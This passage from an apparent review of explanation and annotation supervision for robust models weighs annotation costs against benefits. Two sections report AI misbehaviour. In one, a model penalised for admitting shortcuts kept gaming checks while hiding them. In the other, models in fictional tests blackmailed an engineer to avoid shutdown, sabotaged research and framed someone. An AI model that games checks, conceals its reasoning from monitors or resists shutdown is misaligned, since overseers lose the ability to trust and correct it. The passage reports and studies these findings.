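Ross, Peters and Marasović compared positive and negative explanations. One question was where you would get a dog if you do not have one, and the right answer is a pet store. The positive explanation describes what pet stores sell, and the negative one explains why a park, a rug and the other options are wrong. With 1,000 questions, positive explanations raised the larger BART model's accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%, and negative ones lowered it to 44.2%. Results on the hard questions moved in the same directions. Negative explanations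 are about twice as long, but they still lowered accuracy when cut to the maximum length used for positive ones. Ross and colleagues suggest that the positive explanations helped because they stay closer to the right answer.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) state a more favourable conclusion in their title, *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. The two conclusions are compatible, since the effect in Ross, Peters and Marasović's experiments changed direction with the model, the task and the amount of data. But developers cannot assume that training a model to explain itself will make it more robust.

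### Nineteen unfamiliar datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested self-rationalising models on a much wider range of data. They trained the language models T5-Large and OLMo-7B on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, which adds machine-written explanations to claims and Wikipedia passages. They tested about 700 of the resulting models on 19 other datasets, which covered sentence pairs, fact-checking and detecting false statements in machine-written summaries.

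The choice of training data mattered more than the method for selecting examples from it. With 128 examples per class, OLMo averaged an F1 of 63.2 on the unfamiliar datasets after training on e-FEVER and 55.7 after training on e-SNLI. On HANS, the e-FEVER model scored 65.9 and the e-SNLI model 51.7. The e-SNLI model did much better on its own kind of data, so a test on familiar data would have favored e-SNLI.

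Human-written explanations did not guarantee better predictions on new data. People wrote the explanations in e-SNLI, while GPT-3, an older language model, generated those in e-FEVER. The datasets also differ in subject and length, so comparing them reveals little about the explanations themselves. All the models learned to explain their answers, so the results cannot show whether explaining made them more or less robust than training on labels alone.

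More examples did not reliably help either. T5 did about as well with a few examples per class as with the full dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, human judges rated OLMo's explanations 0.41 on average after it trained on all of e-SNLI, and 0.64 after it trained on 128 examples per class. Yang and colleagues suspect that the longer training made OLMo lose some of what it had learned earlier.

Across models, better explanations were associated with better predictions. The automatic measure used to score explanations had a correlation of 0.48 with human judgements. It assesses whether an explanation justifies the correct label, so it measures a form of plausibility. A model that understands a text well could score highly on both explanation and prediction without using its explanation to reach the label.

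### Grading steps and grading answers

Many current models write their reasoning before the answer. The reasoning can then affect the answer, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Developers often train these models by giving feedback on their own outputs, and can grade either the final answer or the steps that lead to it.

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 6 eggs break. A model writes that 3 times 12 is 38, that 38 minus 6 is 30, and that 30 eggs remain. The answer is right because the two errors cancel. If the solution has $K$ steps and $s_k$ is 1 when step $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, simple versions of the two kinds of feedback are

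$$R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{steps}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k.$$

The egg solution scores 1 for its answer and 0 for each of its two calculations. Feedback on the answer would make the model more likely to repeat both mistakes.

The problem is worse when there are few possible answers. If a model reasons soundly on 60% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 80% right, and a quarter of the rewarded answers are guesses. A shortcut that works throughout training is even harder to catch, because every answer based on it earns the full reward. Feedback on answers has the same limitation as a label in ordinary training, which doesn't show whether the model relied on the bird or the path. Feedback on steps can penalize a solution that infers a contradiction from the word "never",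 even when the label is right.

A grader can assess only what the model writes, so a model can satisfy the grader by changing its reasoning or by changing only how it describes that reasoning. Similarly, attribution alignment can change a heatmap without changing which features the model uses.

A grader who only looks for forbidden statements will accept a solution that omits them. If the grader instead checks whether the steps justify the answer, they will notice a missing step, although a model could fill the gap with an invented justification.

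### A penalty on the reasoning itself

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this kind that Google came across by accident. In one training run of the company's language model, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is something the model does, such as gaming the check on its work, rather than a cue in the input.

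Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only for admissions in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed this increase. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training the written reasoning to appear free of shortcuts made it weaker evidence, as happened with heatmaps after attribution alignment. The loss may be more serious in Google's case, because written reasoning is one of the few places where a person can find a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for.

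### Training on good reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, supervised reasons differently, by giving a model examples to imitate. They work at Anthropic, whose Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In these tests, a model acting on its own has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their main measure is the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

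The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. This changed its behavior surprisingly little. They then generated new responses using instructions encouraging the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. Another dataset used entirely different scenarios, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

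| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about as low as with 85 million |

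Training on advice carried over to the model's own conduct, even though the model never had to act in those conversations, and it took about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misconduct in a separate automated assessment. Training directly on the test-like scenarios reduced misconduct in the three tests but not in the held-out assessments, so it had mainly taught the model to pass one kind of test.

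Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%.

These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because rewriting an answer can change the recommended action as well as its justification. A tighter control would keep each recommendation the same and vary only the reasons given for it. Also, Claude wrote the answers, so the experiment tests reasons based on a document that people wrote rather than rationales that people wrote for each example.

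Google's accidental penalty applied when the model mentioned a shortcut, so the model could reduce the penalty by leaving the shortcut out. Kutasov and colleagues' training gave the model no such incentive, because the advice data contained no admissions to suppress. The data gave the model good answers to imitate, along with reasons that might also apply to situations outside the data.

The two also acted on different kinds of text. Google's penalty applied to the reasoning that developers read to find out what a model is doing. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's separate internal reasoning for these datasets and trained it on reasons written as explanations to a user. They measured success by what the model did in other situations, so the model could not do well just by writing better explanations.

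## What the annotations cost

The annotations in these experiments range from a yes-or-no answer that takes about a second to an expert's marks on a medical article that take half an hour. Annotators could use that time to label more examples instead, so a fair comparison is with what labels alone would have achieved for the same annotation time.

### Highlights against labels

Joshi and colleagues timed workers labeling film reviews and highlighting the words that decided the label. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to annotate 200 short reviews, with three workers for each review. Deciding whether a review was positive or negative took 141 seconds on average. Highlighting the decisive words took 110 seconds when the workers already knew the label, and doing both took 263 seconds.

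They then used these averages to estimate how many reviews workers could annotate in a given time. Starting with 1,000 labelled reviews, they added new labelled reviews, highlights on some of the original 1,000, or new reviews with both labels and highlights. The table shows how many reviews each budget covers and the resulting model's consistency on contrast sets. The starting model scored 71.8%.

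| Extra time | Labels only | Highlights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 reviews, 68.2% | 5 reviews, 73.8% | 2 reviews, 65.0% |
| 30 minutes | 13 reviews, 68.7% | 16 reviews, 72.2% | 7 reviews, 65.2% |
| 5 hours | 128 reviews, 71.6% | 163 reviews, 72.4% | 68 reviews, 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 615 reviews, 71.6% | 783 reviews, 73.4% | 328 reviews, 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 1,229 reviews, 77.1% | 1,556 reviews, 73.4% | 657 reviews, 78.7% |

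Highlights looked even better on unseen datasets of product, restaurant and long film reviews. On average, 30 minutes of highlighting matched about 24 hours of labelling, so 16 highlighted reviews helped as much as 615 newly labelled ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that it is better to collect highlights when the annotation budget is small and labels when it is large.

The evidence for both parts of that conclusion is thin. The starting model's consistency varied by almost seven points between runs, which is more than most of the differences in the table. On artificial sentences that test specific skills, labelling worked best with a 30-minute budget, but it is hard to see why the 13 extra labels from that budget would help more than 1,229. There was no test with sham highlights, so some of the early gain may come from the additional constraint on training.

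At 48 hours, the comparison favours labels for a different reason. That is enough time to highlight 1,556 reviews, but only 1,000 were available, and highlighting all of them would take about 31 hours. The highlight results for 24 and 48 hours are identical, so the experiment does not show what more highlights would have achieved.

The larger budgets are also simulated. Joshi and colleagues suggest that small numbers of new labels lowered accuracy because their annotators differed from the people who labelled the original dataset. But they timed the annotation of only 200 reviews and say they drew the additional examples from the existing training set, so this explanation is doubtful for the larger budgets.

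The recorded times are surprisingly long for short reviews. Workers received 25 cents for a label, 30 for a highlight and 35 for both. Joshi and colleagues report paying at least $16 an hour, but at 141 seconds per label, 25 cents comes to only $6.40 an hour. Either the workers received additional pay or the recorded times include pauses. Adding a highlight to a label takes 87% more recorded time but raises the listed pay by only 40%, so the estimated cost of highlights depends on whether it is based on time or pay.

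A developer with no labels has to pay for both labels and highlights. In the 48-hour results, 657 reviews with labels and highlights did about as well as 1,229 with labels alone, so each highlight was worth roughly one additional label. Annotation quality also fell slightly when annotators did both tasks, with the overlap between their highlights dropping from 0.78 to 0.66.

### Longer texts

Hartmann and Sonntag cite a 2007 measurement by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, in which highlighting doubled the time needed to classify a document. This is close to the 87% increase for short reviews. However, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of text datasets with human highlights, cites work by McDonnell and colleagues in which asking for reasons added little effort on some tasks. One likely explanation is that annotators who have to search a document for evidence anyway can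 mark it with little extra effort.

DeYoung and colleagues also paid for comprehensive highlights, which mark all the evidence for a label:

- A film review took 5 minutes, at $8.50 an hour.
- A Wikipedia document with a yes-or-no question took 21 minutes and cost $1.50 per annotator. Three people annotated each document, for a total of about an hour and $4.50.
- A medical article took 31 minutes and cost $13, because the annotators were medical professionals.

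The Wikipedia task took longer than the researchers expected, and the annotators' pay came to about $4.30 an hour, which the researchers say was unintended. A developer who paid annotators properly would have to spend more than the published price.

The additional effort produces more complete annotations. Comprehensive highlights covered 19% of the text in a sample of film reviews, while the original highlights covered about 7% in the validation reviews. Carton and colleagues found that missing words do more damage than extra ones, which suggests that comprehensive highlights could be worth the effort. However, these highlights were for testing models, so their value in training is unknown.

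There is no comparable figure for written reasons. Hartmann and Sonntag expect writing a reason to take longer than highlighting words, but they found no study that timed both.

### Clicks, boxes and outlines

Image annotations have better timing data, mostly from research on *segmentation*, in which a model assigns every pixel to a category. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues timed workers as they clicked on objects or scribbled across them in *What's the Point* (2015). Their times for other kinds of annotation came from earlier studies. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) adds a faster way to draw boxes.

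| Annotation | Time |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer about an image | 1 second |
| Click on an object | 2.4 seconds, then 0.9 for each further object of the same kind |
| Box around an object | 7 to 10 seconds |
| Scribble on an object | 10.9 seconds |
| Outline of an object | 79 seconds |

The one-second figure is realistic for a simple judgement. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 187 people labelled buildings in post-disaster aerial images, with a median time of 1.3 to 2.0 seconds per building shape.

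Published times per image can understate the differences between annotation types. Bearman and colleagues estimate 20.0 seconds for labels, 22.1 for clicks, 34.9 for scribbles and 239.7 for full outlines, but these totals include about 18.5 seconds spent confirming that other categories are absent. A developer who already has the labels needs to add only the click or the outline, and an outline takes about 33 times as long as a click.

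Difficult images take longer to annotate with every method. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?*, Das, Kukleva and colleagues (2026) put the time to annotate one street scene at 90 minutes for detailed annotation, 7 minutes for coarse annotation, 2.2 minutes for scribbles and 45 seconds for clicks. In *On Smart Gaze based Annotation of Histopathology Images* (2022), two pathologists took an average of 808 seconds to outline a set of regions by hand, 286 seconds to draw boxes and 121 seconds to mark the regions by looking at them. Gaze annotation is attractive when an expert's time is expensive, but it captures only a region's approximate size and shape.

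Quick annotations can still be accurate. About 7% of the clicks that Bearman and colleagues collected landed on a pixel of the wrong category, compared with 6% of the pixels in scribbles. They cite an average error rate of 25% for drawing boxes, but that rate uses a different definition of error.

For a fixed amount of annotation time, Bearman and colleagues trained better segmentation models with clicks than with full outlines. That result doesn't show that clicks would also reduce shortcut reliance, because a click on a cuckoo marks only one relevant pixel, while an attribution penalty requires the boundary between the cuckoo and the path. Of the forms with evidence under distribution shift, boxes take the least annotation time. Rao and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy with boxes on only 1% of the training images.

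### When a box costs less than more labels

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and a box at 3.6 cents on Amazon's labelling service. Their method alternates between ordinary training on labels and adjusting an added layer so that the features of the whole image resemble those of a copy that shows only the boxed region.

Adding boxes reduced the number of images needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of three to ten, and the paper concludes that boxes are more cost-efficient than additional labels. But an image with both annotations costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone, so boxes save money only when the reduction is more than fourfold.

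In their results with simple drawings of foxes and cats, boxes lowered the cost of reaching similar accuracy in one comparison and raised it in another. A model trained on 50 images with boxes, which cost $2.40, was 75.0% accurate, while one trained on 500 images with labels alone, which cost $6.00, was 75.4% accurate. With 500 images with boxes, at $24, accuracy was 87.4%, while 1,500 images with labels alone, at $18, gave 88.1%.

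The break-even point also depends on how much work the label takes. If a label takes one second and a box takes seven, an image with both takes eight times as long as one with only a label. But in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, finding and categorising an object takes about 43 seconds, so a seven-second box adds only 16% to the time. Boxes are therefore more worthwhile when labelling is slow or requires an expert.

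These calculations apply only if more labels would eventually solve the problem, which they may not when every training image contains the shortcut. Tao and Shokri added a small square to each training drawing, on one side for foxes and the other for cats, and tested on drawings without squares. With labels alone, accuracy was 62.0% for 50 images and 60.1% for 1,000. With boxes on 50 images, it was 72.9%. The 50 boxed images cost $2.40, while the 1,000 labels cost $12.

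Removing the squares from the test images is a milder change than reversing them, and the drawings are much simpler than photographs. The result was similar in a test on photographs of two bird species, which used 60 training images and squares whose colour revealed the species. Accuracy was 69.8% with labels, 73.3% with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty and 87.8% with Tao and Shokri's method.

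### 112 questions about each bird

Each concept label is quick to make, but a dataset can need a great many. Koh and colleagues' bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, so labelling every attribute in every photograph takes about 1.32 million judgements. Labelling the attributes once for each of the 200 species takes 22,400. At one second per judgement, labelling by photograph would take 367 hours and labelling by species would take 6.

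The times above give a rough comparison for the same photographs:

| Annotation for all 11,788 photographs | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer about the scenery | 3 |
| One attribute list per species | 6 |
| Click on each bird | 8 |
| Box around each bird, at 7 seconds | 23 |
| Scribble on each bird | 36 |
| Outline of each bird | 259 |
| 112 attributes in every photograph | 367 |

The estimated hours for labelling attributes are probably too low. Finding a bird's crown and naming its colour can easily take more than a second, and an expert may need to look up part of a species list.

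Using the cheap lists means assuming that every bird of a species looks the same, that every listed part is visible, and that the lists distinguish the species. Tao and Shokri found that indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks have identical lists of most likely attributes in this dataset, although grosbeaks have larger beaks. A strict bottleneck trained only on those lists could not learn to tell the two species apart.

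A list of each species' attributes also adds no information about an individual photograph beyond its species label. The list improves robustness through attributes that several species share, so it would offer little protection with only two classes.

Koh and colleagues made their lists by majority vote over annotations of individual photographs, so their results don't quite show how well lists work without that annotation. Lists written directly by an expert might be cleaner, or might leave out variation that the photographs reveal.

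### One rule for many examples

If a shortcut always looks the same or appears in the same place, one rule can replace thousands of annotations. For example, a program can mask the hospital stamp in the corner of every X-ray. In text, the rule can be a list of words.

Joshi and colleagues combined the two word lists they used for film reviews into one with about 170,000 entries. They discarded 136 entries that were positive in one list and negative in the other. The combined list matched at least one word in 93% of the training reviews. Because the lists already existed, the developer did not have to pay to compile them.

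A rule that takes little work to write can still have a bad effect in training. Models that detect hate speech often treat any mention of a group, such as the word "Muslim", as a sign of hatred. Joshi and colleagues made a list of such words and marked them as unimportant and every other word as important. For each group, they then measured how far the false positive rate on texts that mention it differed from the overall rate, and added up the differences.

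Four of the five losses tested made this bias worse on all three datasets. On the data used for training, the total rose from 1.11 to between 1.39 and 2.18. Only the order loss, which requires important words to outrank unimportant ones, reduced it, to 0.56. The other losses push every unlisted word, including words such as "the", towards full importance, so the annotation may have been wrong about most of the text even though the list was reasonable.

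### Annotating only some examples

Annotating only some of the images saves money, even when the shortcut isn't uniform. A few dozen masks were enough for Friedrich and colleagues' grey squares. Yan and colleagues got most of the improvement in which image regions their concept model used with masks on 5% of the images.

For unbalanced data, Tao and Shokri tried to cut costs by annotating only the rarer class. With 100 training drawings, 10 of them foxes, boxes on the foxes alone cost 36 cents and raised accuracy on a related test from 57.3% to 64.2%. Boxes on all 100 drawings cost $3.60 and raised it to 65.7%, so the fox boxes alone gave most of the gain. But when the task was to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, boxes on the rarer class gave only about a fifth of the full gain.

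### Annotations made by other models

A model can also make the annotations, as in the experiments by Elisha and colleagues and by Koebler and colleagues, but it makes mistakes.

Das and colleagues tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which turns a click or other hint into an outline, by giving it points from rough human masks of street scenes. About 92% of the pixels it added were correct, but it found only about 62% of the pixels it should have added. Two newer versions of SAM did no better.

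The effect of such errors depends on whether the mask marks a shortcut or the object itself. SAM may miss part of a shortcut, but the input-gradient penalty worked well with incomplete masks in the tests with grey squares. If SAM outlines a bird and misses its tail, penalizing everything outside the outline discourages the model from using the tail. This kind of error did the most harm in Ghitu and colleagues' tests.

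Human hints can make machine-made masks much better, but only with careful processing. Das and colleagues trained a segmentation model on scribbles and scored the overlap between its output and the correct regions. The score was 62.6 with scribbles alone, 24.2 when they passed the scribbles directly to SAM, and 71.5 when they also separated individual objects, chose the points more carefully and refined the masks during training. Detailed human masks gave 76.0. They estimated that the 2,975 training images would take 109 hours to annotate with scribbles and 4,463 hours with detailed masks.

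Models could fill in concept labels too, but high average accuracy would not be enough. With 112 attributes per bird, a 5% error rate means five or six wrong labels for each one. Random mistakes may partly cancel out across photographs, but a labelling model that infers "webbed feet" from water would pass that shortcut on to the model trained on its labels. Checking a sample of its labels on unusual backgrounds would take little work and help find such mistakes.

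### Doing without annotations

Some methods try to find the shortcut without any annotation beyond the label. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, introduce one called SITAR. A network first compresses each image into a list of numbers $z$, using a training method that encourages each number to capture a separate property. SITAR then computes how strongly each number correlates with the label $y$ and adds noise in proportion:

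$$v_j = \big|\text{corr}(z_j,\,y)\big|,\qquad \bar z_j = z_j + \alpha\,v_j\,e_j.$$

Here $e_j$ is random noise with variance 1, and $\alpha$ sets its overall strength. In practice, SITAR computes the correlation from the average value the network predicts for each number. The classifier is trained to give the right label despite the noise and to give similar outputs with and without it. Pal and colleagues show that, for weak noise, this training includes a penalty on the classifier's gradient, weighted in proportion to $v_j^2$. SITAR therefore resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty, with a correlation in place of the human mask.

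The method reportedly achieves state-of-the-art accuracy under distribution shift, even when the training set contains no exceptions to the shortcut. But it assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do.

In the two-feature example from the theory section, the shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.89 and the core feature's is 0.71, so SITAR adds more noise to the shortcut, as intended. With very strong noise, the best linear classifier weights the core feature and the shortcut in the ratio 1 to 0.625. Accuracy under reversal rises from 9% to about 64%, still below the 84% that a correct mask gives.

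If the noise levels are swapped, so that the core feature is the cleaner of the two, an ordinary classifier already relies mainly on the core feature and scores 91% under reversal. SITAR adds more noise to that feature, and when the noise is very strong, accuracy falls to about 36%. Real networks are more complicated, but correlation alone cannot show which property a person would call the shortcut.

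### Costs and benefits side by side

The table below combines these costs with the best evidence that each form of supervision helps under shift. An empty cell means there is no measurement. The gains aren't directly comparable because they come from different datasets and measures. Several are also the best of many versions.

| Form | Unit cost | Amount needed | Best evidence of benefit under shift |
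|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label for the shortcut | 1 to 2 seconds | Every image, or a small sample from which to infer the rest | Mean worst-group accuracy on nine datasets, 22.3% to 60.5% |
| Judgement of an altered image | | Up to four per image | Mean worst-group accuracy on nine datasets, 22.3% to 63.4%, with a network as the judge |
| Concept list for each class | About 112 seconds for 112 attributes | One per class | TravelingBirds accuracy, 37.3% to 51.8% |
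| Concepts for each photograph | About 112 seconds for 112 attributes | | |
| Click | 2.4 seconds | | |
| Scribble | 10.9 seconds | | |
| Box | 7 to 10 seconds, or 3.6 cents | 1% of training images | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy, 43.4% to 56.1% |
| Outline of the object | 79 seconds | | Up to 4.8 points on clothing images, with exact masks made by a program |
| Mask of the shortcut | | A few dozen for a uniform square | Decoy digits, 78.9% to 98.8% with every image masked |
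| Highlighted words | 110 seconds per short review with a known label; 5 to 31 minutes per long document | | Consistency on film reviews, 73.9% to 81.8% |
| Word list | None per example | One list | Consistency on film reviews, 73.9% to 83.5% |
| Written reason | | 1,000 sentence pairs | 2.0 points on hard sentence pairs |
| Masks made by other models | | 1,500 photographs | ImageNet-A accuracy, 16.1% to 26.1% |
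| No annotation | None | None | VQA-CP accuracy, 40.1% to 48.9%, with a penalty on every answer's score |
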